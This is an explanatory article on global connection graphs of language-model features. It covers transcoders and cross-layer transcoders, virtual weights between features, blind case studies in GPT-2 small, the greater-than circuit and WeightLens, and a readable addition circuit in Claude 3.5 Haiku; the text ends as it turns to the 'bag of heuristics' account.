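# What global connection graphs of language model features have shown, and where they could not be read

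## Features, transcoders and the fixed connections between them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. What it computes depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that stay the same after training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these weights and the activity inside the network to try to work out how a model arrives at its output. Since 2024, they have been able to rewrite large parts of a model in terms of units called features, many of which respond to something a person can name, such as a Polish surname or a number ending in 6. They have also been able to calculate one fixed strength for the direct connection between two features in different layers. The features and these fixed strengths make up a global graph, which people have wanted to read because it holds for every prompt.

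### The residual stream

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole network. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" the stream when it multiplies it by a matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector to it. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into logits, a score for each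 token that could come next.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer moves information between token positions. Each of its several heads computes an attention pattern, which sets how much a position draws on itself and on earlier positions. The head then multiplies the information from those positions by a fixed matrix. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to the stream.

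Because the residual stream is only a sum, one can multiply the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later layer. Elhage and colleagues called the result virtual weights. These weights measure how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Global graphs apply the same idea to single features instead of whole layers.

### Why neurons make poor units

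MLP neurons are the obvious nodes for such a graph because they already exist, but many are polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so a connection between two of them has no single meaning.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trace this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five synthetic inputs into two dimensions and then recover them. When the inputs were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each input was rare, it represented more than two, in directions no longer at right angles to one another. This causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, several others appear to be faintly present too.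 Interference is a smaller problem for rare concepts, because they seldom occur together and a nonlinear function can filter out small amounts of noise. On this view, a small network noisily simulates a much larger and sparser one, which is the network researchers would like to read.

The residual stream is even more crowded. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. According to the 2021 paper on transformer circuits, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1, and an equal number have yet to read from it.

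### How a transcoder works

An early remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a dictionary that describes the activity at one point in the network as a sum of a few features from a large set. These features are readable, but they have no fixed connections across an MLP layer. The layer's neurons sit between the features before it and the features after it, and each neuron is nonlinear, so the effect of an earlier feature on a later one changes from input to input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of the problem this causes. Suppose a test on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate some later feature. The test does not show whether English surnames would activate the later feature too, or whether there are sentences where the Polish surname feature is active and the later feature is not.

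Their answer is the transcoder, which approximates what the MLP layer computes instead of re-describing its activity. A transcoder is itself a small network with one very wide hidden layer, and each hidden unit is a feature with two vectors of its own. The encoder vector determines how active the feature is: the transcoder takes the dot product of the encoder with the residual stream, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The decoder vector determines what the feature writes: the transcoder multiplies it by the activation and sums over all features. In symbols, with x for the input to the MLP layer,

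z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training penalises the squared distance between this output and the real MLP output. It also penalises total activation, so that only a few features are active on any token.

This helps because the only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold. On a given token, an earlier feature's contribution to a later feature's input is its activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The activation changes with the text, but the dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it can be computed without running the model.

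Dunefsky and colleagues also checked whether people could interpret the features. They mixed 50 random transcoder features from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, with 50 sparse autoencoder features, and judged each one without knowing its origin. They found a pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and a possible pattern in 8, compared with 38 and 8 of the autoencoder features. The test covered only one layer of one model, and the researchers were the judges, but the result suggests that transcoder features are about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features.

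It is now less clear that transcoder features improve on neurons as much as the field assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features closely match a single MLP neuron in both encoder and decoder. Such features typically account for over half of all feature activations in late layers. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder across the full range of activations. Neurons also missed narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature had the phrase in its top example 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. The case for using transcoder features instead of neurons is therefore strongest for weaker activations and very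 specific concepts, and probably for early layers, where far fewer features match neurons.

### Features that write to many layers

Training a separate transcoder for each layer is inconvenient because the same concept can persist through many layers, and each layer's dictionary finds it again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which two concepts combine into a third over a few layers. Separate dictionaries would need 13 features, with most connections linking a concept to its own copy in a later layer, while a single dictionary spanning the layers would need only three features.

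One design in that note is the cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at a single layer, as before, but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The CLT therefore reconstructs each MLP output by summing the contributions of features from that layer and all earlier ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model called 18L, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used JumpReLU, an activation function that leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise gives zero. In the largest CLT for 18L, an average of 88 features were active per token.

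The CLT shortens the chains. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues note that the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT does not show this reinforcement, so if the original model works that way, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism.

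Replacing the MLP layers with the CLT and leaving attention unchanged produces a replacement model. For 18L, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. A global graph describes this replacement model, and the original only indirectly. Imitating the MLP outputs closely also does not guarantee that predictions will match the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small set of active neurons, plus one trained linear correction, matched the original model's predictions better than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately.

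### The virtual weight between two features

For two CLT features the virtual weight has to take account of every layer at which the earlier feature writes before the later one reads. Ameisen and colleagues define it as the inner product of the later feature's encoder with the sum of the earlier feature's decoders at the layers in between. Let the source feature s read at layer ℓ_s and the target feature t at layer ℓ_t. Then

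V_st = ⟨ Σ W_dec(s, ℓ), W_enc(t) ⟩, summed over layers ℓ with ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t.

In a residual stream with two dimensions, a feature might write (1, 0) at layer 1 and (0.5, 0.5) at layer 2, and a feature at layer 3 might read with the encoder (2, 1). The decoders sum to (1.5, 0.5), so the virtual weight is 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.5. This weight is the same on every token, so the source feature contributes 7 to the target's input where its activation is 2, and 14 where its activation is 4. If the target read at layer 2 with the same encoder, only the first decoder would count and the weight would be 2. If the source's decoders summed to (1, −2), the weight would be zero, because that direction is orthogonal to the target's encoder.

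A contribution of 7 does not by itself determine whether the target becomes active, because other features also contribute, some negatively, and only the total has to pass the threshold. The example also leaves out layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the stream before each layer uses it. In the 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues treat it as a scale factor, since the rest of the step can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

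### Three routes, of which the virtual weight covers one

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways one feature can influence another on a prompt. In the residual-direct route, just described, the target reads what the source wrote to the stream. In the attention-direct route, one or more attention heads read what the source wrote, transform it, and write the result where the target reads. In the indirect route, the source influences the target through other features that lie between them.

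The virtual weight measures only the residual-direct route, so it misses influence between token positions. Each position has its own residual stream, and only attention passes information from one to another. In one of the team's examples, the 18L model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features active on the word "Digital" promote features for saying a D several tokens later, and that influence goes through attention heads. One can also calculate a fixed weight for each head, but on any prompt the attention pattern scales it, and that pattern depends on the text. The indirect route is less of a problem for a global graph because it is a chain of connections, though whether influence passes along the chain depends on whether the features in it are active.

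### Global graphs and attribution graphs

In a global graph, the nodes are all the features of the replacement model and the edges are the virtual weights, so each replacement model has one graph. With 10 million features, it has tens of trillions of possible edges. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and its nodes are the features active at each token position, the prompt tokens, the candidate output tokens, and "error nodes" for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct. The weight of an edge from a feature is that feature's activation times the strength of its direct paths to the target on that prompt, including paths through attention, with the attention pattern held fixed. (Ameisen and colleagues sometimes call this prompt-specific strength a virtual weight too, but it is not the fixed V_st above.) An attribution graph can have millions of edges before researchers prune it.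 It can show why the model wrote "DAG" after this particular title, but not what the same features do elsewhere. The global graph covers every text, but does not record which connections are active on a given one.

The hope behind global graphs comes from much simpler networks. In a small multilayer perceptron, the influence of one neuron on a neuron in the next layer is just the weight between them, and these weights describe the computation for every input. Virtual weights between readable features might describe a language model's computation in the same way. To investigate the surname question, one could then list every feature with a strong connection to the later one and look for English surnames among them. Ameisen and colleagues speak of estimating a "connectome" of the replacement model, borrowing the neuroscience term for a wiring diagram of the brain. *Characterizing interference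 weights in a tiny language model*, a later note from the same research programme, compares the aim to reading a computer program. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) extends the idea to vision and proposes reading circuits of visual concepts directly from the fixed weights of a CLT.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) argues that the most ambitious vision for the field requires global analysis of this kind, and that interference weights may be the main obstacle. These are virtual weights that exist because many features share a small space, and they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues described the goal as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid", and conceded that their own attribution graphs were valid only locally.

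## Reading one feature at a time from its weights

The simplest way to use a global graph is to study one feature at a time. A researcher picks a feature, lists the earlier features with the largest virtual weights onto it, works out what those respond to, and infers what the chosen feature does. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced this method and tried it on GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model from OpenAI, using one transcoder per layer, each with 24,576 features.

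The chain of features has to end in something a person can read. For this the researchers used what they call a de-embedding. They took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, then ranked the tokens. The ranking depends only on the weights. For one feature in layer 0 (GPT-2's layers run from 0 to 11), the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish surnames. To read a feature in a later layer, they found the layer-0 features most strongly connected to it and read their de-embeddings.

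### The blind case studies

People usually interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, which invites confirmation bias. Someone who has just seen a page of semicolons will look for connections related to semicolons. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran nine blind case studies on features picked at random from the layer-8 transcoder. They could not see the tokens of any prompt and referred to each token by its position in the dataset. They could still run the model on these hidden prompts, record which features were active and how much each contributed, and use anything they could calculate from the weights alone.

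Each study began by searching 12,800 prompts for the few that activated the feature most. For one of these prompts, an algorithm calculated how much each earlier feature and attention head contributed to the chosen feature, kept the largest contributions, and repeated the calculation for those, treating the attention patterns as fixed. This produced a set of paths through features identified only by number. The researchers labelled these features from the weights, formed a hypothesis, and only then looked at the texts.

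Features in layer 0 mostly respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones nearly reveals the hidden prompt. In seven of the nine studies, according to the paper's full list of results, the researchers also barred themselves from seeing which layer-0 features were active. They could still look up which layer-0 features had strong fixed connections to a later feature.

| Guess | What the feature responded to | The researchers' grade |
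|---|---|---|
| Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| "Told" or "said" in an interview | The same | Success |
| "Though" or "although" at the start of a clause | The same | Success |
| Largely uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
| Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
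| Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things, in general | Mostly a success |
| Phrases like "with a total estimated" | Local context | Failure |
| "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects of study, including chemistry and economics | Failure |

That makes five successes, two partial successes and two failures, though one of the successes was a correct guess that the feature made little sense.

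The semicolon feature is an example of the method working well. On the first token the researchers examined, two layer-0 features contributed strongly, and the top tokens of both were variants of the semicolon. Attention heads also carried contributions from earlier tokens: an opening parenthesis six tokens back, a year one token back, and a layer-6 feature two tokens back. The strongest fixed connections to this layer-6 feature included one from a layer-0 feature for Eastern European surname endings and one from a feature for English surnames such as Burnett and Hawkins. For this one feature, the weights show whether English surnames would activate it as well as Polish ones, which a test on a single sentence leaves unresolved.

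The researchers traced paths from the feature being studied back to a parenthesis, a surname, a year and a semicolon, and guessed that it responded to citations. On a second prompt, the paths led to a feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The researchers then confirmed the guess by reading texts that activated the feature being studied, which included citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Many of these had a comma before the year, although no comma feature had appeared on the paths. The researchers tested the same citation with and without the comma and measured activations of 12.5 and 12.1, so the comma hardly mattered. When they replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders, the comma still made little difference, but both activations fell to about 4.9, less than half of their original values.

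The guess "with a total estimated" was wrong, although each step toward it looked reasonable. On the first prompt, a feature two tokens back had strong fixed connections from layer-0 features for "estimated" and "estimate". The second prompt led to "with", "a", "estimated" and "length", and the third to "estimated", "annual" and "revenue". Many of the texts with the highest activations matched the guess, but many with lower activations were quite different, and the researchers concluded that the feature responds to local context. They had used only prompts with very high activations, and just 6 of the 12,800 passed their threshold. They also said they might have suspected a problem because attention heads were heavily involved. Tracing a connection back through a head had produced lists such as "spree", "havoc" and "frenzy", from which they could conclude nothing, and they had the same difficulty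 in other case studies.

The "caught" feature shows a different limit. In the original model, its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball", so it distinguishes the participle from the ordinary past tense. When transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders reproduce the distinction only weakly, so the virtual weights between their features cannot fully explain it.

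### The greater-than circuit

The same paper examined a behaviour that other researchers had already explained in terms of neurons. GPT-2 small tends to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with two digits that make the second year later than the first. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found that the MLP in layer 10 plays an important part in this.

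Dunefsky and colleagues began with a single prompt, where the most important paths ran through attention head 1 of layer 9 into transcoder features in layer 10. They then ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit starting year, and selected the layer-10 features whose activations varied most. To read the connections to these features, they needed a fixed weight that passes through the attention head. They obtained it by transforming the decoder of a layer-0 feature with the head's output-value matrix, which describes what the head copies from one position to another, and taking the dot product with the later feature's encoder:

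weight through the head = f_enc · (W_OV f_dec).

This is the attention-direct route before the attention pattern scales it.

Some of the layer-0 features with the strongest connections of this kind had two-digit numbers among their top tokens. The researchers had not fully expected this, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers. They had used prompts to choose which head and which later features to examine, but they used the weights to find the relevant inputs from the whole vocabulary.

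For the three features that varied most, Dunefsky and colleagues compared two profiles across the 100 possible years. The first measured how strongly each starting year drives the feature, calculated from the ten layer-0 features with the strongest connections through the head, each weighted by its connection. The second measured how much the feature raises or lowers each year's output score. Each feature raised the scores of years after the starting years that drove it most, and lowered the scores of years before them. They suggest that the layer performs the comparison, at least approximately, with a small set of features, each of which is active on starting years in a certain range and promotes the years after it.

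To compare features with neurons, they ranked both by how much their activations varied, kept the top k, and set the rest of layer 10 to zero. The score was the total probability the model gave to years after the starting year, minus the total for all other years, averaged over the 100 prompts. With fewer than 24 units, the transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, and matching that level took many more neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it raised all the years about equally. The paper also gives results without this feature, but the researchers identified it only after seeing the drop, so those results somewhat overstate how well the features did. Even the complete transcoder performed worse than the original MLP.

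*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, later studied the same behaviour with a CLT of 589,824 features trained on GPT-2 small. Goodfire drew an attribution graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", selected the features with the most influence on the ten most likely outputs, and measured what those features did for about 100 starting years. One feature affected the output only for starting years between 06 and 14, and promoted completions from 10 to about 30. This fits the earlier picture of features that each handle a range of years. Goodfire also saw that the features broadly resembled the neurons of Hanna and colleagues, with similar columns in the plots of starting year against promoted year.

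The agreement does not go much further. The feature with the most influence on the completion "18" promoted years above 12, and especially years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 after 90. Another was active only for the starting year 11. A third ranked 14th of 137 features in influence even though it promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggested that averaging over several prompts might remove some of these distractors. The replication supports the idea that sparse features carry the comparison, but it does not test the fixed connections that Dunefsky and colleagues read, because Goodfire chose its features from one prompt's attribution graph.

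### What still needed a prompt

At about the same time as Dunefsky and colleagues, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, also trained transcoders on GPT-2 small. They added sparse autoencoders for the token embeddings and for the output of each attention layer, so that features covered everything that writes to the residual stream. The weight between two features is constant across texts, a property they call "edge invariance". From this they predict that if a feature's main contributor becomes active in a new text, the feature will probably become active too, unless something else in that text suppresses it.

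Their clearest example is a feature that is active inside square brackets. They traced it to a layer-0 feature for the opening bracket, which contributed mostly through head 1 of layer 1. This contribution was 104% of the feature's activation inside a first pair of brackets and 103% inside a nested pair. After the nested pair had closed, it was 314%, because a feature for the closing bracket was now subtracting from the activation through the same head. The circuit is unusually easy to describe in general terms because the head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, so its attention pattern hardly depends on the rest of the text.

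Ge and colleagues' other examples depended much more on the text. In a sentence that contains "WebM" twice, a feature on the second "Web" helped the model predict "M". A feature for "M" at the earlier occurrence supplied 35% of its activation, and seven supporting features supplied another 33%. The fixed weights can show what the attention head copies, but the head copies it only because the second "Web" attends to a position that follows the first one. Ge and colleagues also explained that attention by finding the pairs of features that contributed most to the attention score, but they had to run the model on the sentence to find them.

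Ge and colleagues also compared two prompts, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with the first two names swapped. GPT-2 small completes both with "Mary". Earlier work had treated the two versions alike, and they do involve the same attention heads, but Ge and colleagues found completely different features. The circuit relies on a feature for a name following "and" when "Mary" is in that position, and on a feature for the person or thing a text is mainly about when "Mary" comes first. Someone can tell which of the two sets of connections is in use only by running the model on a prompt. Ge and colleagues wrote that their analysis was specific to certain inputs and might not generalise, which they accepted in exchange for the finer detail.

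### WeightLens

In these studies, people decided which connections to follow and what they meant. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, automated this work with WeightLens, a method that describes a feature by the tokens that activate it. It writes the descriptions without a collection of texts or a second language model. The researchers noticed that many strong virtual weights match connections in attribution graphs but are hard to tell from noise. They therefore assume that a connection is meaningful only if it is far stronger than the others.

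WeightLens works through the layers from first to last. For each feature, it calculates the connection to every token in the vocabulary and to every feature in earlier layers. It keeps only outliers, identified by z-score, the number of standard deviations between a value and the average. The threshold is 3 for connections between features and 4 or 4.5 for connections to tokens, depending on the model. For each earlier feature that passes, it adds the tokens in that feature's description to the candidates. It then runs the model on each candidate token by itself and discards those that do not activate the feature being described. Finally, it merges different forms of the same word.

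Golimblevskaia and colleagues applied WeightLens to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. At least one token passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. They then scored the Gemma descriptions on about 250 features per layer and compared them with two sets of descriptions that language models had written from the texts that most activated each feature. One set came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, and the other from a method called MaxAct\*. The table gives simple averages over the ten layers for which the paper reports scores.

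| Measure (higher is better) | WeightLens | Neuronpedia | MaxAct\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: text written to fit the description activates the feature | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Responsiveness: the feature is more active on natural text that fits | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Purity: the feature is active only on text that fits | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Faithfulness: changing the feature changes the output as described | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

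WeightLens had the highest clarity and the lowest purity of the three in every one of the ten layers. We would expect this from a method that finds a word that reliably activates a feature but misses the other cases where the feature is active. The paper claims that WeightLens matches or exceeds the alternatives only for features that do not depend on context. A language model did the judging, so the small differences in responsiveness deserve little weight.

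Without the check on candidate tokens, the strongest connections could be badly misleading. One layer-20 feature in Gemma responds to the word "all", but the tokens with the strongest direct connections to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. The de-embeddings that had worked well for Dunefsky and colleagues on GPT-2 were useless here. Connections between features were more informative. They led to a layer-18 feature that also responds to "all", and the same connection appeared in an attribution graph for "The team completed all". But the strongest connections to another feature, which responds to insects that live on plants, included one from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

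The check can also discard connections that may be real. One layer-3 feature is active on Python code that draws plots with the matplotlib library. An earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it, which makes sense, but these words do not activate the layer-3 feature on their own. The word "receptor" does, so WeightLens describes the feature by "receptor" and leaves out the plotting code.

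Such failures follow from the design, because a feature that depends on context will not respond to an isolated word. In Gemma and Llama, the share of features with a surviving token was lowest in the middle layers. Most features in layer 12 of Gemma respond to very specific patterns in context. Descriptions written from example texts were also poor for the features that WeightLens could not describe, so part of the difficulty lies in the features themselves. To handle context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a companion method, CircuitLens, which traces contributions through attention heads on real text. It therefore needs a dataset, as well as a language model to write the descriptions. They were wary of reweighting connections by co-activation instead, because the result would depend on the choice of texts.

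### How typical the chosen features are

Starting from one feature can show what drives that feature, sometimes well enough to predict unseen text, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the graph. The nine blind case studies used randomly chosen features, but all from one layer of one small model. Even counting the two partial successes, seven out of nine is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 40% and 97% (95% confidence interval). The greater-than features are even less representative, because the researchers selected them for their part in a task that was already well understood.

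The WeightLens percentages cover far more features, but they measure only the share that have at least one token that passed the check. The plotting feature counts because "receptor" passed. The percentages do not measure what share of a feature's strongest connections make sense, and WeightLens needs the check because many of those connections do not.

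## Two-digit addition: a global graph that could be read

Connections between features are easier to judge when a task has few enough inputs to test them all. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so researchers can record a feature's activity on all of them, then examine the fixed weights between the features involved. Ameisen and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 18L in March 2025, producing the clearest example of a global graph that people could read.

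The researchers ran all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=". They included "calc:" because 18L does much better with it, although Haiku does not need it. Haiku answered every prompt correctly, and 18L answered 98.6% correctly. The researchers kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the prompts and looked at the virtual weights between them. The prompts determine which features appear in the graph, but the weights come from the trained transcoder alone.

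For 18L, the team published the whole graph, with 2,931 features, in an interactive viewer. These features form about 4.3 million possible pairs, compared with tens of trillions for the full dictionary. The worked example and the experiments below come from Haiku, where the patterns are clearer. Both models have similar families of features, but 18L's are less precise, which may explain its mistakes.

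A feature that stored the answer to a single sum, such as 36+59, would be active on only one or two prompts, so the cut-off of 10 prompts would remove it from the graph. The graph therefore cannot show whether the models also memorise some answers.

### How to read an operand plot

An operand plot is a grid with one square for each pair of numbers, coloured by how active the feature is at the "=" sign. Ameisen and colleagues drew one for each feature, as Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had done for neurons in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). A feature's description is usually a guess based on sample texts, but an operand plot covers every possible input, so it describes the feature completely, at least for this task.

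The pattern shows what the feature depends on. If only one of the numbers matters, the plot has stripes parallel to an edge, because changing the other number makes no difference. If only the total matters, the pattern runs diagonally, because adding one to the first number and subtracting one from the second leaves the total unchanged. A regular grid of dots means both final digits matter.

The team sorted the features into three types. Operand features respond to one of the two numbers, lookup-table features respond to a combination of properties of both, and sum features respond to the total. Each type includes features that track a final digit and others that track a rough size.

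| Type | Active when | Pattern in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| Operand | One particular number ends in 6 | Ten parallel stripes, ten squares apart |
| Operand | One particular number is near 59 | One broad stripe |
| Lookup-table | One number ends in 6 and the other in 9 | Separate dots at regular intervals |
| Lookup-table | Both numbers are in the 20s | One square patch |
| Sum | The total ends in 5 | Diagonal lines, ten squares apart |
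| Sum | The total is near 92 | One broad diagonal band |
| Sum | The total ends in 95 | Two diagonal lines, for 95 and 195 |

A second kind of plot shows how strongly each feature raises or lowers the score of each possible answer. Most of the features that matter for addition raise the scores of the answers one would expect from their operand plots. A few have less obvious effects. One promotes numbers that start with 9, another promotes numbers that start with 95, and a third promotes "simple" numbers (small ones, multiples of 100, and a few others such as 360).

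### Tracing 36+59

The team first traced a single sum in Haiku with an attribution graph. Features on the two input numbers represent each number's final digit, exact value and rough size. This information then follows three paths.

On the final-digit path, the features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a lookup-table feature for that combination, which activates a sum feature for totals that end in 5. The other two paths deal with size, one more precisely than the other. Rough operand features activate rough lookup-table features, and together these paths produce a sum feature for totals near 92. The two sum features together activate a feature for totals that end in 95, and the model outputs 95.

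Neither result is enough by itself, because a thousand of the 10,000 sums end in 5 and several numbers are near 92. Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, since 85 and 105 are further away. In general, if the estimate narrows the total to fewer than ten consecutive numbers, at most one of them has the right final digit. The method does not need to carry a 1 to the tens, as people do on paper, because the size estimate already includes it.

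### The same pattern in the fixed weights

An attribution graph for 36+59 does not show whether the model handles other sums the same way. Ameisen and colleagues used the virtual weights to check, and found that the feature for outputs ending in 5 receives input from the "6+9" feature, the "7+8" feature and others like them. Five pairs of final digits have a sum ending in 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8), so the weights describe a general rule, and 36+59 uses only one part of it.

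With operand plots, checking such a connection takes little interpretation. If the "6+9" feature helps to detect totals ending in 5, all its dots should lie on the diagonals of the "ends in 5" feature. They do, because sums such as 36+59, 16+29 and 6+9 all end in 5. A strong positive connection from "6+9" to "ends in 4" would be an obvious mismatch. Readers can often invent a reason for a strong connection between two vaguely described features in ordinary text, but this is much harder when they are comparing two operand plots.

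The team reported that most connections in the restricted graph made sense when they compared the operand plots of the two connected features. Operand features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features, and sum features of different kinds combine into more precise ones. The researchers judged this by reading the graph and labelled the features by hand, so the result is harder to compare with other studies than a measured percentage would be.

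Features from earlier steps also affect the output directly. The "6+9" lookup-table feature raises the scores of answers ending in 5, and rough size features raise the scores of answers in their range. Almost no feature represents the full answer before the last few layers. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe the computation as several partial rules applied in parallel, not a procedure that computes one high-confidence result and then outputs it.

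### Why addition needs an intermediate step

One could imagine a simpler circuit in which operand features connect directly to sum features. Ameisen and colleagues give a short argument for why this cannot work. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. If no earlier feature has combined the two numbers, each contributes its own separate term, so the feature's input for a+b has the form

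I(a, b) = g(a) + h(b) + c,

where g(a) is the contribution of the first number, h(b) that of the second, and c is a constant.

Suppose such a feature is active whenever the total is 5. It must be active on 1+4 and on 2+3. But the inputs for these two sums add up to g(1) + h(4) + g(2) + h(3) + 2c, and the same terms can be regrouped:

I(1, 4) + I(2, 3) = I(1, 3) + I(2, 4).

If both inputs on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too, so the feature must also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which have the wrong totals. The team calls this the parallelogram constraint because the four sums form the corners of a parallelogram on the grid.

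A lookup-table feature satisfies the constraint. For example, a feature for sums whose first number ends in 6 and second in 9 should be active on 36+59, 16+29, 36+29 and 16+59, since all four have those final digits. Its threshold only needs to be high enough that neither final digit can activate it alone. A later feature can add up the outputs of several lookup-table features. The constraint no longer applies to that later feature, because the lookup-table features have already combined the two numbers and applied their own thresholds.

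The argument holds for every transcoder feature, because each one applies a threshold to a single sum. Ameisen and colleagues also apply it to the underlying model's neurons, and suggest that lookup-table features result from the design of both. But many language models, including Meta's Llama models, have gated MLP layers, in which each neuron passes one weighted sum through a nonlinear function that keeps its sign, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. Suppose one sum is 5.5 − (a+b) and the other is (a+b) − 4.5. If a and b are whole numbers, both sums are positive when a+b is 5, and for any other total they have opposite signs. The neuron's output is therefore positive only when the total is 5, so it could detect that total in a single step. In a gated model, the need for a lookup table might come from the transcoder and not from the model it imitates.

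### What happened when the team suppressed features

To check the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values while Haiku worked on 36+59. They kept the attention patterns fixed and measured the effect on later features and on the answer.

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features also suppressed the "6+9" lookup-table features, the "ends in 5" feature and the "ends in 95" feature, while the features for a total near 92 stayed mostly intact. Suppressing the rough size features weakened the size path but did not affect the final-digit path. This is good evidence that Haiku handles the final digit and the rough size separately, at least for this sum.

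The answers are harder to explain. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98. The size path would account for the first digit, and the last digit could come from 9+9, which ends in 8, as if the other 9 had replaced the missing 6. By that rule, suppressing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The researchers warned against reading much into such numbers.

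The graph also does not clearly predict a confident answer in either case. If the model had only lost the final digit, it might have spread its probability over several numbers near 92. The result was closer to this when the team instead suppressed the lookup-table features, which spread the answer over a range of about 5. Suppressing the "ends in 95" feature spread it over a wider band. One possible explanation for the confident answers is that setting a feature to a negative value, unlike just removing it, reverses its effect on everything it normally inhibits, which could activate other final-digit features.

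The method also limits what these experiments can prove. The researchers note that their procedure almost guarantees the expected effect on features directly connected to the ones they change, because it uses the same fixed weights that predicted the effect. Here the change also continued through further features to the output, which is the real test. To change a model's answer noticeably, they often had to push features to negative values instead of just switching them off, and they suspect that their features capture only part of the mechanism. They reported the changed answers for only one sum, so the experiments support the circuit behind 36+59 more directly than the general pattern in the weights.

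### The bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues had already proposed that language models do arithmetic with many simple rules, which they called a "bag of heuristics". They studied neurons instead of transcoder features, in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition.

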